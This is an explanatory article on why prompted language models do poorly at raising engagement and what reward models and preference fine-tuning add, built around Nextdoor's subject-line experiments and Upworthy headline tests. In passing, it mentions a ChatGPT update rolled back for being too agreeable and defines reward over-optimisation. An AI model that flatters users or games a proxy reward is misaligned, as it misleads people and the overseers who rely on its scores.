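# Why few-shot prompting falls short on objectives such as user engagement, and what fine-tuning on preference data adds

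## What do prompting and preference fine-tuning each change in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can steer it in two ways. Prompting adds instructions, and often a few worked examples, to the model's input without changing the network. Fine-tuning trains the network further, so that the same input leads to different output. In preference fine-tuning, the training data record which outputs people chose, rated higher or responded to more.

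The choice between prompting and preference fine-tuning matters most when a text is meant to get a reaction. A company that sends notification emails wants people to open them, and a social network wants posts that people read and answer. Such behaviour is called engagement, and it is measured by clicks, sessions, replies, conversation length and return visits. Prompted models handle many writing tasks well but are less dependable at raising these numbers. The usual explanation is that pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, does not optimize for engagement. This is true, but it is easy to infer too much from it.

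### Pretraining

Pretraining uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, defines the quantity that training tries to minimise, the log-loss. For a text made up of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ it is

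$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $i$ given the tokens before it. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average of this loss over the whole collection of texts. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often writers continued such a text in each way.

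The formula includes the text and the model but no measure of how readers respond. Each token in a headline therefore counts equally, whether a million people clicked the headline or nobody did.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues the text it is given. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush and continues with executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning the same Llama model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

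### Prompting

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the text the model produces, its completion. The weights fix a probability for every possible completion of every possible prompt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which researchers call the model's policy. Someone who adds $k$ worked examples, or demonstrations, draws the completion from

$$P_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Few-shot demonstrations change what the model conditions on but leave its parameters $\theta$ unchanged. If the user deletes the demonstrations from the prompt, their effect disappears.

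Few-shot prompting is in-context learning with a handful of demonstrations. The terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper reports tests of the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as would fit into the input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot), all without updating its weights.

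Demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3% to 71.2%, according to the summary by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*. The model had no documents to consult, so the gain came from better use of information already in its weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with demonstrations. These results fit the description of in-context learning in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. The GPT-3 paper left open whether demonstrations teach the model a new task or help it recognise one it learned in pretraining. A later Bayesian account takes the second view and treats demonstrations as evidence about what sort of document the model is continuing.

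### Fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training the model with the same log-loss but replaces miscellaneous web text with examples of the desired output, such as questions with good answers. This changes the model's weights, so it produces the new behaviour without demonstrations in the prompt.

SFT still works token by token towards one given text. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses, and it works by comparison. As Lambert explains, the training signal indicates which of two responses is better, and therefore also what the model should avoid, which a set of good examples cannot show. (The formulas for turning such comparisons into weight changes differ from method to method.)

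Both kinds of fine-tuning can use far less compute than pretraining. According to Türkoğlu, InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the preference stage, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Together, the two stages used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, not counting the cost of the human labels. Developers of frontier models now use a much larger share of their compute for training after pretraining, but much of the increase has gone into training models to reason about problems with checkable answers, which has little to do with engagement.

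### Tasks and objectives

"Write a subject line for this post" is a task, whereas "Write the line most readers will click" is an objective because it specifies a quantity to increase. The example comes from *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attempt by Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, to have a language model write subject lines for emails that each contain a single post.

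Anyone can judge the task by reading the result. The line is about the right post, or it is not; it fits on a phone screen, or it does not. Reading is a poor guide to the objective, which is a fact about what several hundred other people will do. In symbols, it is an expected value:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

The prompt $x$ (here, the post with its instructions) comes from the mix of posts the service handles, the policy $\pi$ produces a text $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the reaction to it, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form, but its reward also depends on the reader, because one person may click on a sentence that another ignores. The $r(x,y)$ used here averages over readers.

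A computer can calculate the log-loss from stored text alone. The reward can be observed only after someone has seen the text, and only for the text that person saw. If a user received line A and ignored it, we cannot tell from the log whether the same user would have opened line B. Kiyohara and colleagues treat this missing feedback as the central difficulty of learning from clicks. Their method keeps the language model frozen and learns only which prompt to send it, so an objective of this kind does not necessarily require fine-tuning.

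One task can serve several objectives, and they can conflict. A misleading email subject line may get more clicks this week but lose subscribers by the end of the month. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down "time spent or clicks" as measures of success but says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are also a form of engagement, measured over a longer period.

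The standard way to compare two texts on such an objective is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns each user to one version and compares how the two groups behave. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups other than the version they saw is due to chance. For clicks, the company compares each version's click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item was shown.

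These rates can be very low. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the test records of Upworthy, an American publisher, in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*. Upworthy tested several combinations of headline and image for every article between 2013 and 2015. Across the archive, readers clicked 8,182,674 times on 538,272,878 showings, or about 1.5%. At that rate, a version shown to 1,000 people gets around 15 clicks, and one with a true click rate a fifth higher gets around 18. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. Getting reliable information about $r$ therefore takes more traffic than most writers have.

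### What training text records about readers

Text on the web mostly records what people wrote. Companies usually keep data on how others responded separately, in their server logs. *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content* (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Enron corpus, about 600,000 emails from the collapsed energy company that developers have used as training text. A model can learn from the corpus how office emails read, but the corpus has no data on who opened a message or how long they kept it open.

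Where a page does display reactions, the people who prepare training data tend to remove them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that discards any line consisting of a counter such as "3 likes". *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning web text that deletes lines in which a number accompanies a word like "shares", "upvotes", "views" or "followers". It classes these lines as boilerplate, along with cookie banners and login forms, which is sensible for next-token prediction. Probably little is lost, because "212 likes" can't be converted to a rate without the number of people who saw the post, and there is no second version of the post to compare it with.

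Still, reactions do get into training text, by at least three routes.

- **Votes.** The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange lets users score answers. For LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, the developers sorted the answers to each question from highest score to lowest, as *RedPajama* (2024) reports. *YuLan* (2024), which documents an open-source model, describes a stricter rule: keep only answers with a score of four or more, and at most five per question. Readers' votes thus shaped what LLaMA saw first on a page and what YuLan saw at all. But a vote for a programming answer mostly means that it solved the problem, which is a long way from a click on an email.
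- **Advice.** The web is full of guides to writing headlines and subject lines. Research papers add to them: *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, an analysis of the Upworthy tests, recounts how Upworthy and its contemporaries used experiments to arrive at the style now called clickbait.
- **Published experiments.** The Upworthy archive itself is free to download, with headlines, showings and clicks side by side for 150,817 tested versions. It is about as direct a record of $r(x,y)$ as exists in public, with some flaws. Matias and colleagues found that randomisation had failed in some tests over about half a year, and the style it documents has aged, since Facebook changed its ranking in 2016 to show such headlines less.

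Pretraining does not target engagement, but the pretraining data includes plenty of text about what people click on. It includes far fewer examples that pair a particular text with the measured response to it, and hardly any from the audience that a given company writes for.

Next-token prediction can teach a model how audiences react if the training text includes their reactions, so the limitation is more in the data than in the log-loss. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote reactions out as ordinary text, with sentences giving a video's number of views and its percentage of likes, and fine-tuned a model to predict the reactions from the content and the content from the reactions.

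### Human feedback in commercial chat models

Companies prompt chat models that developers have already fine-tuned on human preferences, so a weak result on clicks should not be attributed to pretraining alone. The effect of that fine-tuning depends on whose preferences the developers used and what those preferences were about. For InstructGPT, OpenAI employed about 40 labelers, mostly English speakers, who ranked answers to users' requests. The labelers preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

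That feedback was about how well an answer served the person who asked for it. Writing from Nextdoor's perspective, Zeng and colleagues note that such training typically aims at following general instructions regardless of the user, while the reactions they wanted vary widely between platforms. A labeler comparing two email subject lines may well favour the clearer and more informative one, but that preference doesn't establish whether a Nextdoor user will open the email.

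Chat companies have since drawn on their own users' reactions as well. OpenAI rolled back a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and says it then changed how it uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term usefulness than to whether users liked an answer in the moment. Approval of a chatbot's reply is still a different measure from clicks on someone else's email.

### From reactions to training

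A company can run A/B tests for years and keep the better version each time without training a model. To train on the results, it first turns them into preference data. The simplest form is a pair of texts for the same prompt, with a mark on the one that did better. Lambert writes this as $y_c \succ y_r$, where $y_c$ is the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one. At Nextdoor, users' clicks determined which text was marked, and Zeng and colleagues counted a subject line as the winner only if the two click-through rates differed by more than about 10%.

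Such pairs can be used to train a reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, which takes a prompt and a text and returns a score for how well people are likely to receive the text. The score estimates $r(x,y)$ before anyone has seen the text. The generator, the model that writes the text, can stay unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, it produces $N$ candidates and the system shows users the one with the highest score. Zeng and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but Lambert reserves that name for a procedure that also fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring candidates.

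The other use is to train the generator itself. The developer can run SFT on the winning texts, use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring output more likely, or apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the chosen and rejected texts without a separate reward model. A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people do, and training can keep raising the score after the real outcome has stopped improving, which is called reward over-optimisation. Best-of-N sampling carries a milder form of this risk because it also favours overrated texts.

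## What happened when Nextdoor tried to raise clicks by prompting?

Before 2023, Nextdoor made the subject lines of its single-post emails by copying the first few words of the post. Many posts begin with "Hi neighbors" or something equally uninformative, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could write better subject lines. Their paper claims that prompted models struggle with engagement because they weren't trained for it.

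In the A/B tests, one group of users received emails with the opening words of a post as the subject line, and another group received the same kind of email about the same posts with a subject line written by ChatGPT. The main measure was sessions, or visits to Nextdoor. Since only the subject lines differed, any difference in sessions should mostly reflect their wording. The tests compared ChatGPT's wording with that of a neighbour, who hadn't written the opening words as a subject line.

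### Prompting ChatGPT for a subject line

Nextdoor first asked ChatGPT to write an engaging subject line for each post. This led to 6.5% fewer sessions than using the post's opening words as the subject line.

ZenML's *Optimizing Email Engagement Using LLMs and Rejection Sampling*, a second-hand summary by a software company that catalogues such projects, includes some of ChatGPT's subject lines. One was "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which sounds like an advertisement. Another post consisted of the words "Sun bathing" and an emoji, and ChatGPT turned it into "Soak Up the Sun: Tips for Relaxing Sun Bathing Sessions", although the post had no tips. ZenML also reports that in an early test, ChatGPT's subject lines got only 56% as many clicks as the neighbours' own words. Sessions fell much less, probably because people also visit Nextdoor without clicking on one of these emails.

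The team then changed the task and asked ChatGPT to copy the most interesting part of the post word for word, using the first ten words if those were interesting. The new prompts also included a few examples, so this was few-shot prompting in the usual sense. A copied phrase can't contain invented facts, and it keeps the neighbour's voice. ChatGPT sometimes exceeded the ten-word limit, so the team's software cut off anything after the tenth word.

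With extraction, the loss in sessions shrank from 6.5% to 2.8%. The team A/B tested several versions of the prompt, but after a few rounds the improvements became marginal, and no version beat the opening words.

Changing the instructions therefore removed more than half of the original loss with the same model and weights, which is a substantial effect for prompting. But the new instructions also made ChatGPT's lines more like the baseline. A prompt that made ChatGPT copy the first ten words every time would have brought the loss to about zero, so the improvement may partly reflect lines that differed less from the baseline.

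### Push notifications and invitations

The same team tried prompting on two other kinds of message. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments with push notifications, the short messages that appear on a phone's screen. Each notification had a subject and a body. The baseline truncated the neighbour's text in each field, and the alternatives used GPT to write both fields.

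In the first experiment, GPT summarised the post in the third person. The second kept GPT's summarised subjects and compared three ways of producing the body: extracting a phrase, summarising in the first person, and turning the post into a question. The third kept those three kinds of body but extracted the subject from the post. The table gives the share of notifications that users opened, with the baseline in each experiment set to 100.

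| Body of the notification | Subject summarised | Subject extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person summary | 87.9 | not tested |
| Extracted phrase | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| First-person summary | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Question | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Every version did 6% to 14% worse than the baseline, and every p-value was below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The examples suggest some reasons. GPT changed one neighbour's "Hit and run!!!" to "Unseen driver flees". A parent's post began "My kids got told by someone", which breaks off where a reader might want to know more, and GPT's version was "Kids' Halloween Disappointment". The body then explained that the children had been told they were too old to trick or treat. Zeng, Huang and colleagues suspect that such summaries gave people the whole story, so they had no reason to open the notification, and that "Neighbor's kids" felt more distant than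 "my kids". Some subjects were wrong, such as "Pond Discovery: Frisco" for a post titled "Frisco/Prosper Scanner".

After the second experiment the team concluded that results improved as GPT's text got closer to the original post. The third experiment doesn't bear this out very well. With both the subject and the body extracted, the notifications should have been closest to the original, yet the open rate was 91% of the baseline's, compared with 94% before. (The two experiments had separate baselines, so a difference of three points may not mean much.)

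The other test used emails inviting people to join Nextdoor. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about popular posts in the recipient's neighbourhood, and a marketing employee rewrote it to fit the company's guidelines. The rewritten paragraph replaced one in a template that Nextdoor had improved over several years. A week after the first email, sign-ups were 18% lower than with the old template. After four weeks the two groups were almost level, but by then everyone had also received three more emails with the old text. The experiment was small, with fewer than 10,000 emails per group, and the results come without a significance test. It is weak evidence about GPT-4, especially since a person rewrote its text.

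### Collecting preferences from clicks

The email tests also produced the data for a different approach. For each post, Nextdoor sent the post's opening words to one group of users and ChatGPT's line to another. The team dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends, then divided the click-through rate of ChatGPT's line by that of the opening words. ChatGPT's line was the winner if the ratio was above 1.10, and the opening words were the winner if it was below 0.90. The team left out the pairs in between, where the difference was too small to be informative.

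This produced about 50,000 examples. ChatGPT's line won in 40% of them and the opening words in 60%.

Sessions fell and ChatGPT's lines were worse on average, but they did better on 40% of posts, presumably including those that began with "Hi neighbors". A system that could recognise these posts in advance could use ChatGPT's line for them and keep the opening words for all the others.

According to ZenML, lines that team members expected to be more engaging often did worse in the tests, so the team used clicks as labels instead of writing rules or asking people to rate the lines.

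Clicks are noisy, though, as the Upworthy figures showed. Suppose two subject lines are equally good, each with a true click rate of 5% (chosen only for illustration), and 300 people receive each. Each line should get about 15 clicks, and a result such as 17 to 15 is enough to declare a winner. With these numbers, chance alone would produce a "winner" about three times in four. Larger groups reduce the problem, but ZenML says that a post went to only 600 users on average. Many of the 50,000 labels are therefore probably close to random, which limits the accuracy that even a very good reward model could reach with this data.

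### Training a judge

The team used the 50,000 examples to fine-tune a reward model. Given a post and a subject line, the model outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the line is engaging. The team adjusted the output so that it was nearly always one of these two words, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For each new post, the system scores the post's opening words and ChatGPT's line, then sends the one with the higher score. This is best-of-N sampling with $N = 2$, except that one of the two candidates comes from the old rule.

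The two papers differ on which model the team fine-tuned. The first names ada, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and the second names GPT-3.5, but both report an accuracy of 66.85%. The difference may not matter much, because ZenML says that larger models predicted clicks no better than small ones, as one would expect if noise in the labels was the main limit.

A model that was only prompted to judge, without fine-tuning, got 42.5%.

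If the test set has the same 40/60 split as the whole collection, always choosing the opening words would be 60% accurate, and always choosing ChatGPT's line would be 40% accurate. The reward model was about seven points more accurate than always choosing the opening words, while the prompted judge was less accurate than random guessing. A judge that picked ChatGPT's line at random 87.5% of the time would also score 42.5%, so the prompted judge's result looks a lot like a general preference for ChatGPT's style. Reversing all of its answers would have given 57.5%, which is still worse than always choosing the opening words.

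Zeng and colleagues also report the reward model's precision and recall. Precision, 0.67, is the share of its choices of ChatGPT's line that were right. Recall, 0.37, is the share of ChatGPT's winning lines that it found. Together with the 40% of posts on which ChatGPT won, these numbers determine how often the system would use ChatGPT's line at all:

$$\frac{\text{recall} \times \text{share of ChatGPT wins}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.37 \times 0.40}{0.67} \approx 0.22$$

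For 1,000 posts, the outcomes would be roughly as follows.

| | ChatGPT's line got more clicks | Opening words got more clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chose ChatGPT's line | 148 | 73 | 221 |
| Reward model chose the opening words | 252 | 527 | 779 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

This adds up to 675 correct choices out of 1,000, close to the reported accuracy. (With a share of 41% instead of 40%, the match is almost exact.)

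So the system would send the opening words for nearly four out of five posts. It would miss most of the posts on which ChatGPT's line was better, and it would be wrong a third of the time when it used ChatGPT's line. It can still do better than always sending the opening words, because the 148 improvements outnumber the 73 mistakes.

### The result with the reward model

In the A/B test, the combined system raised sessions by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1% compared with the opening words. Nextdoor then deployed the system.

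The table above gives a rough way to check whether this is plausible. Using ChatGPT's line for every post gives 400 improvements and 600 losses per 1,000 posts, a net loss of 200, and doing so lowered sessions by 2.8% in the A/B test. The reward model's choices give a net gain of 75. If improvements and losses are all about the same size, this should raise sessions by $2.8\% \times 75/200$, or about 1.05%. The calculation is too crude to expect such close agreement with the measured 1%, but it suggests that the reward model's modest accuracy is enough to explain the result.

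Using ChatGPT and the reward model together gave Nextdoor a 1% gain over using neither. Adding the reward model to ChatGPT improved the result by 3.8 points, from −2.8% to +1%, but Nextdoor could have recovered the first 2.8 points by turning ChatGPT off.

A 1% gain is worth having for a company of this size. Nextdoor's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2023* (2023) reports 40.4 million weekly active users, so an increase of 0.4% would be about 160,000 people if it held for all of them. But weekly users had fallen by 3% since the previous quarter, a much larger change, which Nextdoor attributes to sending some users fewer notifications. It was also cutting back on notifications about crime and safety, which got a lot of engagement but made the platform seem negative. The number and subject of the messages apparently mattered more than their wording, and the company was willing to give up some engagement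 in the short term.

The published email results include neither margins of error nor p-values, though the push notification results include p-values. A large platform can easily measure a 1% change in sessions, and the company kept the system, but readers can't check how precise the email results are.

The team also gave the reward model more than two candidates to choose from, but this produced no clear further gain online. Additional candidates probably don't differ much when the prompt allows only phrases copied from a short post, and a reward model that is right two times in three will often pick the wrong one.

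The system makes one choice per post and stores it for all recipients. This keeps costs down, but it means that everyone who gets a ChatGPT line for a post gets the same one. A company that copies this system also has to keep showing some users text it expects to do worse, because the reward model has to be checked against fresh data. Nextdoor kept one small group of users on the opening words and another on ChatGPT's lines, regardless of their scores, so that it could compare the model's predictions with new clicks every day. If accuracy fell by 10%, the team retrained the model.

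### Training the writer

In all of this, ChatGPT itself stayed the same. The fine-tuning that raised engagement was fine-tuning of the judge.

Zeng and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of the generator on the winning subject lines. The fine-tuned generator mostly reproduced the opening words of the post. Its subject lines had an average reward model score only 0.4% higher, and this figure doesn't measure user behavior. Nextdoor didn't deploy the fine-tuned generator.

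The paper's explanation, which seems right, is that the data were limited and skewed towards the baseline. The opening words won in 60% of the examples, and SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so copying the start of the post was the easiest pattern to learn. Copying is also a reasonable policy, since the opening words beat ChatGPT's lines on most posts, but it only reproduces the rule the company started with, at greater expense.

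The failure is only weak evidence about other ways to train a generator on preferences. SFT on winners discards the losing lines, which help show which posts need something other than their opening words. Reinforcement learning and DPO use that information, but they may not have been practical. Zeng, Huang and colleagues, describing a different Nextdoor project, mention that the commercial interfaces suitable for production supported only SFT.

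In *Unlock the value of generative AI with local data* (2024), a page for advertisers, Nextdoor says "We fine-tuned ChatGPT" to generate subject lines, but according to the paper, the deployed generator was a prompted ChatGPT without fine-tuning. The page describes the reward model correctly, so this is probably just loose wording, but a reader who saw only that page would wrongly credit the gain to a fine-tuned ChatGPT.

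More recent systems have trained the model that writes the messages, with better results. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system for a social media platform that generates push notifications and uses a reward model to choose among them. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists PushGen's methods as supervised fine-tuning and a reward model trained on pairs. Click-through rates rose by 14.08% where the new text replaced the platform's earlier machine-generated text, but the number of daily active users rose by only 0.067%. As at Nextdoor, clicks on one type of message changed much more than the number of people using the service.

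*PushGen* reports a result for the whole system, so it is hard to say how much came from training the writer and how much from the reward model. The baseline also matters. Agrawal finds reported click gains of 8% to 14.5% when language models replace fixed templates, but only 1% to 2.5% when they replace more developed systems that already fill in details about the user. These figures come from different companies with different methods, and Agrawal warns against comparing them directly. Nextdoor doesn't fit the pattern well, because its baseline was very simple, copying only the first few words of a post, and it still beat prompted ChatGPT. One explanation may be that the copied text was written by people for the same audience, even though the software was crude.

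### Was pretraining the reason?

Zeng and colleagues say prompting gave weak results because generative models write without feedback on how users react, and because their text often lacks the distinctiveness and authenticity of human writing. The follow-up paper puts the first cause more strongly: pretrained models "are not trained specifically to optimize user engagement". They do lack this training, but neither paper tests whether that is why ChatGPT lost.

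The lack of training for engagement is probably not the full explanation, because nobody trained the baseline to optimise engagement either. The baseline is a rule that copies words, with no objective and no knowledge of users. Lack of training could explain why ChatGPT failed to find the best possible subject line, but it can't by itself explain why ChatGPT did worse than a rule with the same deficiency.

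The second cause explains this better. If readers prefer a neighbour's voice to something that looks like marketing, a post's opening words have an advantage even if nobody optimised them. That would also explain why extraction recovered more than half of the loss in sessions, and perhaps why push notifications did better with a first-person summary than with a third-person one, though the two ran in separate experiments. Good summaries may also satisfy readers' curiosity, leaving them less reason to click. Better instructions can help with that. For example, one of the extraction prompts told GPT not to give away all the information in the post, but that version still did worse than the baseline, so either the instruction wasn't enough or GPT didn't follow it well.

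The follow-up paper also treats ChatGPT as a model that had only been pretrained. But ChatGPT was also trained on human feedback, and its release made that method widely known, as the online edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, notes. That training may have made the results worse, because raters who reward clear and complete answers encourage the kind of tidy summary that Nextdoor's users ignored. Testing this would require giving the same prompts to a base model and to a chat model made from it, which Nextdoor had no reason to do.

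The best-supported part of the explanation is that ChatGPT lacked information about this particular audience. Training on fifty thousand examples of what Nextdoor's users clicked was enough to make a small model a better judge than either a prompted model or the policy of always using the opening words, so the examples contained something useful that the prompted model didn't have or didn't use. This leaves open how the data should reach the model. The push notification prompts that Zeng, Huang and colleagues print contain detailed rules and a few invented examples, but no record of which earlier lines had won or lost. The team used its A/B test results to choose between prompts, and used the clicks on individual posts only for training.

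## Can a prompted model tell which text people will click?

Nextdoor's prompted judge picked the better of two subject lines less than half the time. That was one model on one company's data, with partly random labels, so it is weak evidence about prompted models in general. Researchers can easily study prediction on a larger scale by checking a model's guesses against finished experiments. Most of this work uses the Upworthy archive.

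A model that can't tell which of two headlines will get more clicks can hardly optimize for clicks when it writes one, although predicting clicks well doesn't guarantee writing good headlines.

### GPT-4 on Upworthy's headlines

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used the 17,681 Upworthy tests that compared headlines rather than images. For each test, a model had to pick the headline with the highest click-through rate. The researchers set aside 3,263 tests for evaluation and used most of the rest to train the methods that needed training.

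Their prompt told the model to act as a digital media expert, explained what makes a headline catchy and listed the candidates in random order. The few-shot versions also included two or five earlier tests with their winners, the same ones for every question. In some runs the researchers deliberately marked the wrong headlines as winners. The table shows how often each model picked the real winner.

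| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 37.9% |
| Two, correct winners | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Two, wrong winners | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| Five, correct winners | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| Five, wrong winners | 30.6% | 38.3% |

Ye and colleagues report 33.02% for random guessing, so GPT-3.5 was close to chance and GPT-4 was a few points above it. Giving GPT-4 two demonstrations helped slightly, and giving it five helped no more than giving it two.

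The paper's figure for random guessing is higher than expected. Half of the 17,681 tests have four headlines and most of the others have five or six, so a random guess should be right about 25% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but part of the reason is probably that the evaluation tests average 3.69 headlines, compared with 4.37 overall, which puts chance at 27% or higher. This set was also easier than most, since one of the trained methods scored 46% on it but only 40% to 41% when the researchers divided the archive in five other ways. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the percentages.

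That trained method was very simple. An OpenAI model converted each headline into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents the text, and a linear regression learned from past tests how those numbers relate to click-through rates. It picked the winner in 46.28% of the tests. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that the researchers fine-tuned to predict click-through rates, reached 46.86%. (They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights inside the network.)

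The paper's main comparison is between different models, but in a footnote Ye and colleagues report a closer one, for which they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned model picked the winner in 48.82% of the tests. They had found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4 with prompting alone, so fine-tuning improved accuracy by roughly nine percentage points over the best prompt.

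### Demonstrations with the wrong winners

GPT-4's results changed little when the demonstrations labeled the wrong headline as the winner. Correct labels gave better results in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, but Ye and colleagues report that the differences were not significant. With wrong labels, GPT-4 still did slightly better than with no demonstrations. If it had learned from the demonstrations what Upworthy's readers like, the wrong labels should have misled it. The demonstrations seem to have clarified the task, while the model hardly used the information about which headlines had won.

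The idea for this check came from Min and colleagues, who found in 2022 that replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones barely affected performance. They argue that demonstrations help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text to expect and the set of possible answers. But Kossen, Gal and Rainforth later found that predictions almost always depend on the labels to some extent, and that models can learn new tasks from a prompt but have trouble overriding preferences they acquired in pretraining.

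The Upworthy version of the test is inconclusive because two or five winners contain very little information about an audience. More relevant examples might do better. Jung and An (2026) tested this in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model. For each pair of Upworthy headlines, their software found the ten most similar of 4,928 earlier pairs and added them to the prompt with their winners. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.2%, where chance is 50%.

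This is a large gain for prompting, and it suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the earlier result implied. But Jung and An didn't repeat the test with wrong winners, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the outcomes. They also changed other parts of the set-up between the two conditions, including part of the system prompt.

### How much of the error is chance?

A score of 46% looks poor, but as at Nextdoor, noise in the clicks limits how well even a perfect judge could score. Suppose that one headline has a true click rate of $p_1 = 1.5\%$, that another is 10% better, with $p_2 = 1.65\%$, and that $n = 3{,}500$ people see each. These numbers of views and clicks are typical of the archive. The expected totals are about 52 and 58 clicks, but each total varies by around seven clicks through chance alone. The probability that the better headline gets more clicks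 is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)/n}}\right) = \Phi(0.50) \approx 0.69$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So the better headline wins only about 70% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take around 37,000 views per headline.

The problem gets worse with more candidates. If three headlines have a true click rate of 1.5% and a fourth has 1.65%, the fourth comes first in a little under half of tests. Someone who always picked the headline with the highest true rate would then score about the same as the fine-tuned Llama.

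Real headlines often differ by more than 10%, so the limit on the actual archive is higher than in this example. Ye and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 39,158 pairs, more than a quarter of all the pairs in their tests. If every headline were equally good, about 5% of pairs would show such a difference by chance. A headline that is 25% better would beat a single rival nearly nine times out of ten with the same number of views.

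The labels are even less reliable because randomisation failed for half a year of the archive's tests. *TEA-Time* (2026) traces the failure to a misconfigured web cache that served visitors one version at a time, and the archive's maintainers estimate that it affected about 22% of all tests. Jung and An removed these tests, but Ye and colleagues don't mention doing so.

People also do badly at this task, and noise can't explain it. Ye and colleagues showed students pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly and asked which they found more attractive. The students chose the real winner 45% of the time in one survey and 52% in another. The paper reports neither figure as significantly different from 50%, though with thousands of answers, 45% looks low enough to be worse than chance. The students were giving their own preferences a decade later, not predicting what Upworthy's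 readers had clicked. Still, the result fits Nextdoor's experience with its own team's guesses.

### Tests with 2026 models

GPT-4 is an old model, and better models may have solved the problem. Jung and An tested Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model than Sonnet 5.5, along with several open models. They trained on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. From each test they took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in clicks, dropping tests in which no difference was significant. This left 2,892 pairs for the evaluation.

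| Method | Click results it used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B Base, prompted | None | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | None | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | Ten similar pairs per question | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | None | 72.1% |
| Regression on embeddings | Training set | 74.7% |
| Regression on Qwen3-8B's internal activations | Training set | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Training set | 83.2% |
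| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Training set | 86.5% |

Prompted models have clearly improved, and an accuracy of 72% is far above chance. But Opus 5.5 was still slightly less accurate than a regression on embeddings, and 11 points less accurate than a fine-tuned model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Using more computation to answer didn't change this much. On a subset of 600 pairs, Jung and An set Opus 5.5 to a high level of reasoning and took the majority of five answers, which raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 73.7%. The small fine-tuned model got 81.0% on the same pairs. The wording of the question also mattered. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was right 61% of the time when asked which headline got the higher click-through rate, but only 51% when asked which headline it would click.

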